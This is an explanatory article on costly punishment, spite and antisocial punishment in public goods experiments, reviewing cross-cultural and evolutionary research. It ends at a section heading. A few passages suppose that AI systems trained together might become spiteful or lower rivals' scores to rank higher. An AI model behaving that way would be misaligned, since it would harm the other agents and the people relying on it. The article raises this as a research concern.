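# Punishment, spite and antisocial punishment as companions of evolved cooperation

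## What are punishment, revenge, spite and antisocial punishment?

Humans cooperate with people who are not their relatives, for example by paying taxes, hunting in groups and sharing fisheries. They also harm one another at some loss to themselves. They often harm people who take from a common effort without contributing, and many economists and biologists think this kind of punishment helps sustain cooperation. But they also harm people who did nothing wrong, or who contributed the most. Researchers call parts of this behaviour punishment, revenge, spite or antisocial punishment, but they do not always use these terms in the same way.

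The larger question is whether the selection that made humans cooperative also made them punitive and spiteful. The same question now applies to AI, because developers can train AI systems in groups and reward them for cooperating, which might also produce these harmful traits.

### The public goods game

Much of the evidence comes from the *public goods game*, a laboratory game in which each contribution benefits everyone in the group but costs the contributor more than it returns to them. The numbers below come from *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, for which Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same game with students in 16 places around the world.

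Four anonymous players each receive 20 tokens, worth real money. Each decides how many to keep and how many to put into a group project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including any who put in nothing. So a contributed token earns the group 1.6 tokens, but the player who contributed it gets back only 0.4.

If all four contribute everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the project holds 60 and pays each player 24. The three contributors end with 24, while the fourth ends with 44, the 24 plus the 20 tokens they kept. That player is a *free rider*, a group member who benefits from others' contributions but gives little or nothing. Free riding gains 12 tokens (44 against 32) whatever the others do, because a player who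 keeps 20 tokens always gives up a return of only 8.

The punishment version of the game adds a stage in which players see what everyone contributed, and each may assign up to ten deduction points to any other player. Each point costs the punisher one token and takes three from the target. Four points, whether from one punisher or several, remove 12 tokens and cancel the gain from free riding, and a fifth would turn it into a loss.

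| Situation | Each contributor | Free rider | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contribute 20 | 32 | – | 128 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 | 80 |
| Three contribute, one does not | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| The same, after one contributor buys four points | 20 for the punisher, 24 for the other two | 32 | 100 |

Within the round, then, punishment destroys 16 tokens and makes nobody better off, but it can pay off in later rounds. Herrmann and colleagues kept the same four people together for ten rounds, and if a free rider starts to contribute 20 tokens, each of the others gains 8 tokens a round. A contributor who bought all four points would recover the cost in a single round. The other two contributors would gain the same 8 tokens without paying anything. Each would be a *second-order free rider*, a cooperator who leaves the cost of punishing to others. In a one-round game, a player who cared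 only about money would never punish, because there would be no later rounds in which to recover the cost.

### Naming the acts

*Costly punishment* here means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce another's, whatever the target did. Biologists often use the word "punishment" more narrowly. *Punishment* (Raihani and Bshary, 2019) takes a definition from earlier work by Clutton-Brock and Parker in which the target must have cheated, the victim must accept a temporary loss to harm the cheat, and the cheat must then cooperate better, which benefits the punisher. A penalty that only provoked a fight would not meet this definition, but it would count under the wider meaning, which doesn't require punishment to work.

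Herrmann and colleagues classify punishment by comparing the punisher's contribution with that of the person punished. *Prosocial punishment*, which many papers call altruistic punishment, is costly punishment of someone who contributed less than the punisher. *Antisocial punishment* is costly punishment of someone who contributed as much as the punisher or more. These labels describe relative contributions, not the punisher's character. If Ada gives 20 tokens, Ben 10 and Cleo 5, punishing Ben is prosocial for Ada but antisocial for Cleo. Punishment also counts as antisocial when two players each give 10 and one punishes the other in the hope of making them give more next time. Herrmann and colleagues accept that some of the antisocial punishment they measured may have had this aim.

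*Counter-punishment* is punishing someone because they punished you. Revenge is a broader everyday word for any harm done in return for a harm, including theft. Counter-punishment is often also antisocial punishment, because the people most likely to have punished a free rider are high contributors. But when a cooperator punishes a free rider in return, the counter-punishment is prosocial because the free rider contributed less.

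In models of the public goods game, a *loner* is a player who stays out and takes a fixed payoff. With the numbers above, a loner who receives 25 tokens would earn more than members of a group where nobody contributes and less than members of a group where everybody does. In machine learning, *relative-performance selection* means keeping agents based on how they rank against one another, not on their own scores. An agent can then improve its chances of being kept by lowering a rival's score.

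### The act and the motive

These definitions don't include the punisher's motive. Suppose one contributor has 24 tokens and the free rider has 44. A contributor who wants to deter needs to buy four or five points. One who cannot bear to be behind needs all ten, because each token spent closes the gap by only two, and both players then have 14. Someone angry might spend any amount. Someone who likes doing harm might also buy ten points, and would have been as happy to spend them on a cooperator. An observer who sees ten points go to the free rider therefore cannot tell whether the motive was rivalry, anger or pleasure in harm.

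*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) defines a *spiteful preference* as a motive to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions, and *vengefulness* as a spiteful preference directed at those seen as having done wrong. It distinguishes vengefulness from punishing as a means to something else, such as better behaviour in future. Punishment used as a means need not be benign, though. Jensen (2010), in *Punishment and spite, the dark side of cooperation*, notes that punishment which deters free riding can also intimidate others into doing almost anything.

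The ultimatum game shows how hard it is to infer people's motives from their actions. One player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* (2015) warns that the standard game cannot distinguish enforcing fairness from spite or competitiveness, although researchers long interpreted the rejection of low offers as enforcing fairness. *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment* (2017) sorted people who punish into altruistic and spiteful groups and found that two brain regions involved in reward, the caudate nucleus and the nucleus accumbens, were larger in the spiteful group. The paper infers that only spiteful punishers anticipate pleasure from rejecting an unfair offer. The size of a brain region is weak evidence for that, but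 the result does suggest that earlier studies had grouped different kinds of punishers together.

A better method is to change something that affects only one of the motives. For example, in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018) let some participants remove three units from a target for each unit they spent, and let others remove only one. At one for one, punisher and target lose the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change and a wish to narrow it gives no reason to punish. Experimenters can also keep the punishment secret. Raihani and Bshary cite experiments in which people punished even though the target would never learn of it, which a conscious wish to teach the target a lesson can't explain.

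The trigger can vary too. In *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, Jensen, Call and Tomasello let captive chimpanzees knock away another's food. The chimpanzees did so when the other had stolen the food from them, but not when they were merely worse off. In *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024) compare this with a study in which capuchin monkeys removed a partner's food whenever the partner had more, however it got the food. They call the chimpanzees' behaviour punishment and the capuchins' spite. It would be a stretch to treat either label as settled, because theft prompts both deterrence and vengefulness, and taking food from a partner who has more could be rivalry.

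A tendency to punish can also evolve because it deters mistreatment, even if the punisher feels only anger and isn't trying to deter anyone. Krasnow and colleagues (2016) studied people who could punish someone for mistreating a third party. When participants did not know how the offender would treat them personally, they inferred it from how the offender treated others, and punished accordingly. When they did know, they based their punishment on that instead. Krasnow and colleagues conclude that the human tendency to punish evolved to defend personal interests.

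### Evolutionary spite and spiteful preferences

*Evolutionary spite* is behaviour that lowers the lifetime fitness of both the actor and the target, whatever the actor's motive. Biological altruism is also defined without regard to motive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* (2003) measures it in expected offspring.

Whether a harmful act is spiteful depends on how the actor's lifetime reproduction is counted. An essay in Undark (2018) describes spite as accepting an absolute loss for a relative advantage, so that having one fewer offspring can be worthwhile if others have fewer still. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, count only offspring that survive to adulthood, which means many such cases are not spite. Suppose an animal spends effort wrecking its neighbours'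 nests and so produces nine young instead of ten. If the neighbours' losses free up enough territory for six of the animal's young to survive instead of five, its fitness has risen and the harm was selfish. True spite requires the harm to fall on individuals less related to the actor than their competitors are.

So a spiteful preference can exist without evolutionary spite. Macé and colleagues describe how people give way sooner to someone they believe will bear heavy losses to hurt them, so the person with the spiteful preference may come out ahead over a lifetime. Evolutionary spite can also exist without a spiteful preference. *Spite versus Cheats* treats the production of pyocins, toxins that the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* uses against competitors, as spiteful behaviour, although a bacterium has no preferences.

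Laboratory games don't directly measure reproductive success or the desire to harm. Players lose tokens rather than offspring, and their willingness to destroy someone's money depends partly on the other options available. Watson and colleagues point out that many experiments on spite only let participants do harm or do nothing. When they let 346 people pay to either raise or lower a partner's score, the overall tendency was towards altruism.

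### How cooperation and harm could spread together

*Coselection* is the spread of a second trait under the same selection that spreads cooperation. It could happen because one motive produces both traits, because one environment favours each of them separately, or because one trait creates the conditions for the other. The traits would be hard to separate if they shared a motive, but if they shared only an environment, changing one feature of it might be enough.

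Some economic models use a single number to represent both how strongly a person returns kindness and how strongly they punish unkindness. If this is accurate, the people most willing to cooperate without the threat of punishment should also be the most willing to punish. Weber and colleagues tested this by first recording how much each participant would contribute for every level of contribution by the others. They classed 49% as conditional cooperators, who give more when others do, and 27% as free riders, who give nothing regardless. The participants then played a single round with punishment. Among those who met someone who had given less than they had, 57% of the free riders and 44% of the conditional cooperators punished, a difference that was not statistically significant. The result does not support the view that one motive underlies both behaviours, though a comparison of 46 people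 could have missed a modest link.

The link between punishment and spite looks stronger. In four studies, Martínez and Maner found that people with more spiteful personalities were more willing to pay to punish selfish behaviour towards a third party, and that a desire for retribution statistically accounted for the association. A shared motive can therefore link punishment to spite without linking either to cooperation. In organisms without motives, traits can instead be linked by being inherited together. *Spite versus Cheats* cites theory in which punishment can spread when it starts out rare, if it is genetically linked to cooperation.

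In a small group whose members meet repeatedly, helping benefits the helper because others return the help, and retaliation benefits the retaliator because it deters others. Selection could favour both habits through separate psychological mechanisms. The two traits would then vary independently between individuals but increase together in settings that favour both. An experiment could test this by changing one feature of the setting and checking whether only one trait changes. *Punishment as a Means of Competition* (Paál and Bereczkei, 2015) reports a strongly competitive public goods game with 80 people, in which contributions fell steadily while players punished one another to gain rank. This hints that competition can sustain punishment where cooperation is failing.

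**One trait creates the conditions for the other.** Punishment gives people a grievance, which makes the punishers targets for revenge. The Undark essay suggests that the order may have been the reverse, with a tendency to harm others coming first and later being used to enforce cooperation. Evidence for this kind of link has to show that the second trait follows from the first. Adding the first trait to a group should bring out the second, and removing it should make the second fade.

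Antisocial punishment is usually more common in societies where cooperation is low, but comparisons between societies cannot show which is the cause. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) reports an experiment that varied the share of cooperators directly, and antisocial punishment rose as cooperators became more common. Participants played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. It is still unknown whether antisocial punishment would also rise with the share of cooperators in groups of four.

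## How does punishment sustain cooperation, and what does it cost?

Without punishment, contributions to a public good start fairly high and then collapse. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) cites a survey of 12 such experiments in which people began by contributing 40% to 60% of their tokens on average. By the final round, 73% of the 1,042 participants gave nothing. Fehr and Gächter wanted to know whether punishment would stop the decline.

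### The Zurich experiments

In early 1996 they had 112 students play the four-player game described above, with the same endowment and returns. Punishment worked differently than in the later version by Herrmann and colleagues. Each point took away 10% of what the target had earned in the round, and the price per point rose as one person bought more for the same target. One point cost 1 token, three cost 4 and ten cost 30. If a free rider had earned 44 tokens, three points would remove about 13, slightly more than the 12 gained by free riding. A single punisher would pay 4 tokens for the three points, while three punishers who bought one each would pay 3 in total.

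Every participant played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in an order that varied between sessions. Forty of them stayed in the same group of four throughout. The other 72 moved to a new random group after each round.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
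| Changing groups, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the fixed groups, 82.5% of people contributed everything they had in the final round with punishment, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the final round without it. Punishment worked less well in two of the ten fixed groups, where contributions ended at only 10.5 and 13.5 tokens, and people in the changing groups never settled on a common standard.

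The penalties were heavy, and larger for people who had contributed less. In fixed groups, someone who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which cost them about two-thirds of their earnings for the round. Penalties of that size made free riding unprofitable, and people seem to have understood this quickly. Contributions rose in the first round after the experimenters introduced punishment and fell in the first round after they removed it, so the threat alone had an effect. After a penalty, low contributors in fixed groups gave more in the next round in 89% of cases, by an average of 4.6 tokens. That figure probably overstates each penalty's effect, since some of those people would have moved towards the group average anyway.

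The threat of punishment also affects people who would never have needed punishing. Without punishment, a conditional cooperator can respond to a free rider only by not contributing, which also hurts the other contributors. Fehr and Gächter argue that a minority of selfish players can lower everyone's contributions in this way, and that punishment lets the others discipline the selfish players and keep contributing.

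### Why the last round and one-time meetings matter

Experiments with fixed groups alone cannot show why people punish, because someone who expects to spend nine more rounds with a free rider may punish to get more cooperation later. That reason is absent in the last round and in one-round games.

Standard economic theory predicts zero contributions in every cell of the table above if all players care only about money and all of them know this. Nobody will punish in round ten, so nobody has a reason to contribute in that round. Punishing in round nine then can't improve round ten, so nobody punishes in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

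Changing groups also removes the investment motive from the earlier rounds, because if a free rider reforms after a penalty, the extra contributions go to other people. However, with 24 people in a session, a participant still had about a one in three chance of meeting at least one member of the old group in the next round, although neither would have known it. Fehr and Gächter (1999) report two further sessions, in a longer version of the same paper, in which no participant met anyone twice under the same rules. Contributions did not differ significantly from those in the other changing groups, and people still punished in the last round.

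The same two economists published a better-known experiment in 2002, described in Sigmund's *Punish or perish?* (2007). Groups played six rounds without punishment and then six with it, and players never met the same person twice. Contributions fell in the first six rounds and rose quickly in the next six.

Fehr and Gächter think anger drives this punishment. They asked 33 people who had not played the game to imagine contributing 16 francs while two others gave 14 and 18 and a fourth gave 2. The median anger at the fourth person was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. It was 4 when the respondent and the two others had given only 3 to 7 francs. When respondents imagined being the free rider among high contributors, they expected the others' anger to reach 7. The sample was small and the game was imaginary, but a selfish player who expects that much anger has a reason to contribute.

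The experiments rule out a conscious hope of earning more money in the game as the motive for punishing, but the anger could still have evolved because it deterred cheats. Dreber, Rand and colleagues, in *Winners don't punish* (2008), point out that for most of human history people lived in small groups, met repeatedly and usually found out what others had done.

### How large the effect is elsewhere

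Balliet and Van Lange (2013), in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation*, collected 83 comparisons between games with and without punishment, covering 7,361 participants in 18 societies. In the Zurich experiment of 2000, punishment raised contributions by 1.35 standard deviations in changing groups and 1.65 in fixed ones. In the 2002 experiment, it also raised them by 1.35. Many of the other effects are smaller, and some are close to zero or slightly negative. The main finding is that punishment raises contributions more in societies where people trust one another more.

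People will punish strangers they never expect to see again, but the individual results also suggest that punishment does much less to raise contributions when nobody has had a chance to experience it. In nine of the samples people played only once, and all nine effects lie between −0.17 and 0.31. Six of these samples came from Russia, where the effect was also modest in a repeated game, but even the two Swiss samples reached only about 0.3. Sigmund similarly observes of the Zurich work that the threat of punishment has some effect at once, but its full effect appears only over several rounds.

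### The second-order free-rider problem

When a free rider reforms, everyone in the group benefits, but only the punisher gave something up to bring that about. This makes it hard to see how a tendency to punish could survive natural selection, or a culture where people copy whoever is doing well. Sigmund addresses this problem by asking which types could spread in which populations.

If almost everyone is a free rider and only a few people contribute and punish, the punishers find targets everywhere and constantly use up their own resources punishing them. Each free rider seldom meets a punisher and so loses little. The punishers end up with less than everyone else and die out.

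Suppose that almost everyone contributes and punishes. A lone free rider is punished by nearly everyone and loses more than it gained by free riding, so free riding dies out. But a third type, which contributes and never punishes, can spread. When there are no free riders, there is nobody to punish, so this type earns exactly what the punishers earn and can become more common by chance. When a few free riders appear, the punishers give up some of their earnings to suppress them and the third type does not, so the third type earns slightly more.

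Contributors who don't punish are second-order free riders, because they rely on cooperation that punishers sustain. As they replace the punishers, eventually too few punishers remain to keep free riders down. The free riders then spread, and both kinds of contributor disappear.

One remedy would be to punish people who fail to punish. But then someone can save money by punishing only free riders and not those who fail to punish them, so the same problem arises again. Sigmund adds that when free riders are rare, failures to punish seldom come to light, so selection hardly acts against them. He also notes that experiments had found no evidence that people punish non-punishers.

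### The group-selection answer

In 2003 Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson proposed a solution based on a difference between two costs. Contributors bear the cost of contributing in every round, however many others contribute, while punishers bear the additional cost of punishing only when there is someone to punish.

The two costs can be far apart. Suppose that in a group of 100, contributing leaves a person 12 tokens worse off than free riding, before any penalties, and each punisher spends one token on every free rider.

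| Free riders in the group | Cost of contributing | Extra cost of punishing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 | 50 |
| 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 |
| 0 | 12 | 0 |

With one free rider left, a punisher earns only one token less than a second-order free rider, and with none left the two earn the same. Selection within the group then acts very weakly against punishing. Competition between groups can favor punishing, because a group with many punishers keeps its contributions up and may outlast or replace a group without them. That advantage might easily outweigh a loss of one token but be far too small to outweigh a loss of 12. So group selection too weak to sustain contributing directly could sustain punishing, which would then sustain contributing.

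As the top row of the table shows, punishing is ruinous when free riders are common, so the model works only if punishers are already common. Battu (2021), in *Evolution of altruistic punishments among heterogeneous conditional cooperators*, similarly objects that group-selection models in general can explain why punishment lasts but not how it emerges. Sigmund thinks conflict between groups likely shaped courage and comradeship, but finds it less compelling that it shaped the concern for fairness that people show in economic games. He considers models in which people can stay out of the game a more promising explanation of how punishment began.

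Battu offers another explanation, which does not rely on group selection. In his simulation, each of 100 agents has a threshold, the number of donations in the previous round that makes it likely to donate too. Agents with low thresholds donate readily and tend to punish agents with higher thresholds than their own. After three rounds of the game and a chance to punish, agents tend to copy others who have earned more. Thresholds started anywhere from 1 to 100. After 20,000 generations, they averaged about 8 when a penalty removed 3 units from its target, and 17 when it removed 0.9, so the population had shifted strongly towards agents that donate readily and tend to punish.

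This result depends on one number controlling both donation and punishment. An agent in the model that becomes more willing to donate also becomes more willing to punish, which leaves little room for second-order free riders. The experiment by Weber and colleagues described earlier doesn't support such a link in people.

### What punishment costs

Higher contributions do not make a group richer if it spends the gains on penalties. Fehr and Gächter report that groups in the Zurich experiment earned about 40% less in the first round with punishment than in the first round without it. Groups with fixed membership began to earn more with punishment than without it in round four, and by round ten they earned roughly 20% more. Groups with changing membership earned more with punishment only in the last two rounds, ending about 10% ahead. The losses came early because people contributed less then,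 so there was more to punish.

Over a whole experiment, punishment often costs participants more than they gain from the added cooperation. Dreber and colleagues reviewed the earlier studies and found that punishment had reduced average earnings in four, made no significant difference in three and raised earnings in one. They acknowledge that it might do better in longer games.

The Zurich figures give some reason to expect this. A loss of 40% in one round takes about two rounds of 20% gains to recover, and a ten-round game ends soon after the gains begin. In 2008, Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton tested the effect of game length with British groups of three, who played either 10 or 50 rounds. In Balliet and Van Lange's table of results, punishment raised contributions by 0.71 standard deviations in the shorter game and 1.95 in the longer one. These figures measure contributions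 rather than earnings, but if people in a long game contribute more and seldom have to punish after the early rounds, their earnings should also be higher.

Dreber and colleagues studied which players earn the most. They had 104 people in Boston play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, with a 75% chance of another round after each one. A player who cooperated paid 1 unit, and the partner received 2 units in one version of the game and 3 in another. A player who defected took 1 unit from the partner. Some participants could also pay 1 unit to make the partner lose 4.

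When players could punish, cooperation rose from 21% to 52% of decisions in the first version and from 43% to 60% in the second, but average earnings did not change significantly in either. The reported rates imply that the losses from punishment roughly offset the gains from cooperation. In the first version, each act of cooperation created 1 unit overall and each act of punishment destroyed 5. The additional cooperation therefore added about 0.31 units per decision, while punishment, at 7.6% of decisions, removed 0.38. In the second version, cooperation was worth more and people punished a little less, so the gain was 0.33 and the loss was 0.29.

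The people who punished most earned least. In the first version, none of the five highest earners ever punished. To check whether the punishers had just met more defectors, Dreber and colleagues looked at what people did straight after a partner defected. High earners tended to defect in return, while low earners tended to punish. The pattern also held in the last quarter of the interactions, when everyone had had time to learn.

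Two reasons count against applying this finding directly to public goods. First, defecting in return hurts only the original defector in a pair, but in a group of four it also hurts the two loyal contributors, whereas punishment can single out the defector. Second, the winners may have owed part of their success to the losers, whose punishment made the threat believable and so led the winners' partners to cooperate more. The winners would then be second-order free riders, and the theory predicts high earnings for them.

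### Punishment outside the laboratory

Critics including the philosopher Francesco Guala, the cognitive scientist Nicolas Baumard and the anthropologist Frank Marlowe argue that costly punishment by peers is rare outside the laboratory. If they are right, the experiments show what people do when given a means of punishing, but are much weaker evidence of how real groups keep people cooperating.

Fehr and Gächter give examples from ordinary life. During the American fuel shortage of 1979, drivers got into fistfights over places in petrol queues, and someone shot a motorist dead for pushing in. During the British miners' strike of 1984, people in mining communities boycotted shops and cinemas and expelled strike-breakers from football teams, bands and choirs. The petrol queue is close to the laboratory case, because the punisher took a large risk to harm a stranger. The strike is less close,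 because whole communities acted together and each remaining singer loses very little when a choir expels someone.

An experiment that Sigmund reviews gives the critics some support. Players alternated between a public goods game with punishment and rounds in which they could pay to help one another. They could therefore penalise a free rider by withholding help, which saved them money. They used this cheaper sanction and paid for less direct punishment than players without the option, although they did not give up direct punishment altogether. They also aimed more of it at free riders, and the combination raised contributions more efficiently.

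Defenders can reply that effective punishment ought to be rare. As Sigmund notes, once most people cooperate, a group ideally needs punishment only as a threat. In the last few rounds of the Zurich fixed groups, nearly everyone contributed and there was much less punishment than at the start, yet contributions dropped as soon as the experimenters removed the option to punish. This explanation is hard to check in the field, because where nobody punishes, the threat may be working perfectly or there may be no threat. Better evidence would come from places where people lost the ability to punish for some unrelated reason and someone recorded what happened to cooperation afterwards.

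Research in small-scale societies casts some doubt on the view that punishment held early human groups together. Balliet and Van Lange cite findings that people in these societies used punishment to sustain cooperation more often where markets were stronger or more people had adopted a world religion. Markets and world religions are recent in evolutionary terms. People may still have punished free riders long before either existed, but we can't reliably infer how much from the punishment seen in modern laboratories.

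For punishment to have selected for cooperation, the penalties must have left free riders worse off than contributors. The Zurich results make this plausible. It is harder to explain why punishing would have spread, since it must have benefited either the punishers or their groups. In Boston the punishers lost out and their groups gained nothing measurable. A group benefit is more plausible where people stay together for a long time, as in a band of foragers, but this helps to explain only why punishment persisted. Dreber and colleagues suggest that costly punishment evolved for other purposes, such as forcing weaker individuals to submit and establishing dominance. On that account, people were already willing to harm others even when it left them worse off, and selection for cooperation may only have turned that willingness against free riders.

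## How often are cooperators punished, and how does this differ between societies?

Most of the experiments described so far took place in Western Europe and the United States, where antisocial punishment is rare. Herrmann and colleagues found it in all 16 cities where they ran their experiment. In some cities people punished high contributors about as heavily as free riders, and contributions were no higher with punishment than without it.

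### The experiment in 16 cities

The participants were 1,120 undergraduates in 15 countries. Each group played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, usually in that order. Players who lost tokens to punishment did not learn who had punished them, so anyone who wanted revenge had to guess whom to punish.

Herrmann and colleagues measured how heavily participants punished by averaging what participants spent on punishing others, grouped by how far the target's contribution was from the punisher's own. The averages include people who spent nothing. In Boston, for example, participants spent an average of 0.96 tokens on punishing someone who had contributed 1 to 10 tokens less than they had, and 2.74 tokens on someone who had contributed 11 to 20 less.

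The table lists the cities from the least antisocial punishment to the most, with average contributions out of 20 tokens.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
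| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |

When participants could punish each other, average contributions ranged from 29% of the endowment in Athens to 90% in Boston. Without punishment, the range was much narrower and the cities ranked quite differently. Students in Muscat gave slightly more than students in Boston, while those in Melbourne gave the least and later gained the most from punishment. So the cities where people often punished cooperators were not simply those where people were reluctant to cooperate.

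The cities differed strongly in antisocial punishment but only weakly in how they punished free riders, and the latter difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Free riders could expect to be punished almost anywhere, but whether contributing more offered any protection depended on the city.

In the game with punishment, students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). They already contributed less in the first round, before anyone had been punished (−0.78), so the penalties themselves cannot explain the whole difference. Students may have expected antisocial punishment, or something else may have lowered their contributions.

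### Where punishment failed

In five of the 16 cities, contributions with punishment did not differ significantly from contributions without it. Earlier experiments in the United States and Western Europe with comparable fixed groups had always found higher contributions when punishment was possible.

When players could not punish each other, contributions fell over time in almost every city, but when they could, contributions held steady or rose everywhere. In Athens they held steady at a low level. In a game much longer than ten rounds, punishment might therefore have been better than no punishment even in some of the cities where it failed, but this experiment was too short to show that.

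The failures seem to come from how low contributors responded to punishment. In all but one city, people who gave less than their group's average and were then punished gave more in the next round, but the increase was statistically significant in only 11 cities. The increase for each point of punishment was smaller in cities with more antisocial punishment (correlation −0.87).

This is understandable if a full contribution attracts as many punishment points as no contribution, because a free rider who switches to contributing fully gives up 12 tokens and is punished just as much. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that people in some cities may feel less ashamed when others punish them. Their data can't separate the two explanations, because either would weaken the response to a penalty.

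Differences between cities could have many causes, so Herrmann and colleagues also compared groups within the same city, using 273 groups and controlling for how much each group contributed in the first round. On average, an extra point of antisocial punishment went with contributions about 1.3 tokens lower over the remaining nine rounds, while an extra point of punishment for free riders went with contributions about half a token higher. When they did not separate the cities, the figure for antisocial punishment was 2.2 tokens, so a good part of that relationship came from differences between cities. The remaining relationship doesn't prove that antisocial punishment lowered contributions, since a group where cooperation is failing may also become more hostile.

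Another problem with the scoring is that it can count a penalty as antisocial even when the target gave well below the group's average. If one player gives 4 tokens, another gives 5 and the other two give 15, a penalty from the first player on the second counts as antisocial. *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?* counts such cases separately. Students in the more antisocial cities had more chances to punish in this way (11.8% of all opportunities to punish, against 5.8% in the other cities) and used a larger share of them (28.5% against 16.5%). Differences in opportunity therefore don't fully explain the difference between cities, although some of the punishment labelled antisocial may be less hostile than the label suggests.

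The argument that punishment helped cooperation to evolve depends on free riders ending up worse off than contributors. In a population that behaved like the students in Athens or Riyadh, both free riders and contributors would have lost tokens to punishment.

### Civic norms, the rule of law and trust

Herrmann and colleagues looked for features of the wider society that might predict how the students behaved. They measured norms of civic cooperation with the World Values Survey, an international poll that asks people how justifiable they find tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging on public transport. Their measure of the rule of law was an index covering the courts, the police, contract enforcement and the likelihood of crime.

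Students spent more on antisocial punishment in countries with weak civic norms and in countries with a weak rule of law. Both relationships held when the two measures were in the same regression. Students also punished free riders more heavily where civic norms were stronger, but this punishment was not significantly related to the rule of law.

Herrmann and colleagues argue that private punishment works best where legal institutions also work well, because fewer people there punish cooperators. This contradicts what one might have expected, that people make up for weak courts by punishing more themselves. Herrmann and colleagues add that the damage from antisocial punishment gives modern societies a reason to leave punishment to the state.

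The regressions on antisocial punishment use about 20,000 decisions from only 15 countries, and all the students in a country share the same scores for civic norms and the rule of law. Herrmann and colleagues allowed for people in the same group of four behaving alike, but not for people in the same country, so their calculations overstate the strength of the evidence about countries.

There are also too few countries in the sample to show which feature of a society matters. Antisocial punishment was related to many other national measures, including one of how collectivist a society is, and such measures tend to be correlated with each other. For example, across the 18 countries that Balliet and Van Lange compared, trust was higher in countries that were richer, more equal and more economically competitive.

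Balliet and Van Lange found that punishment raises contributions more in high-trust societies, even after allowing for national wealth, democracy and features of the experiments. The share of people who say that most people can be trusted explained 11% of the variation in this effect. The opposite result was also plausible, because people in low-trust societies expect others to contribute only under threat. One explanation for the finding is that people in high-trust societies can count on one another to punish free riders and not cooperators.

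Individual countries don't always fit the pattern. Saudi Arabia had the third-highest trust score of the 18, yet contributions there were slightly lower with punishment than without it. Turkey had the strongest civic norms in the same data, but punishment had little effect on contributions there. Raihani and Bshary point out that the published experiments may also overstate the benefits of punishment. When Balliet and Van Lange corrected for studies that seemed to be missing from the literature, the average effect of punishment fell from 0.77 standard deviations to 0.57.

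Their meta-analysis is also less independent of the 16-city experiment than it looks. Fifteen of its 83 comparisons come from that experiment, including the only ones for ten of the 18 countries. If the students in Athens or Riyadh were unusual, the meta-analysis would have the same flaw.

### From student samples to societies

Herrmann and colleagues chose students of similar age and middle-class background who mostly did not know one another. Age and class are therefore unlikely to explain the differences between cities, but the students were not necessarily representative of their countries. Students may be a more select group in one country than in another. The researchers also sampled only one university in most countries, so they could not distinguish national differences from local ones.

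Switzerland had two samples, which allow a small check on whether one sample can represent a country. Students in Zurich and St. Gallen contributed similar amounts, both with punishment (16.2 and 16.7 tokens) and without it (9.3 and 10.1). In Balliet and Van Lange's list, however, the effect of punishment in British experiments with fixed groups and ten rounds ranges from −0.79 to 2.24 standard deviations, which is wider than the range across all the cities of the 2008 experiment. Some of those British experiments changed the rules of punishment and some were small, so the spread is not a fair measure of how much British people differ, but it does show that it is risky to characterise a country by one experiment.

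Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni (2010) separated the influence of cultural background from differences between individuals and between groups. Even after accounting for those differences, cultural background substantially affected cooperation, particularly when people could punish. The differences between cities are therefore unlikely to come just from a few unusual groups. But this analysis can't separate a country's culture from anything else that students at one university have in common.

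Studies of students also provide little evidence about people in small-scale societies. Joseph Henrich and colleagues had already compared many such societies, but mainly with one-round bargaining games, in which researchers can't observe whether punishment sustains cooperation. Some bargaining experiments did find something resembling antisocial punishment. Herrmann and colleagues note that people in some places rejected offers that were more than fair, which costs both players money and so hurts the generous one. Harm to generous people is therefore not confined to students, although a person may reject a large offer out of suspicion, which differs from punishing a cooperator in a public goods game.

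### Who punishes cooperators

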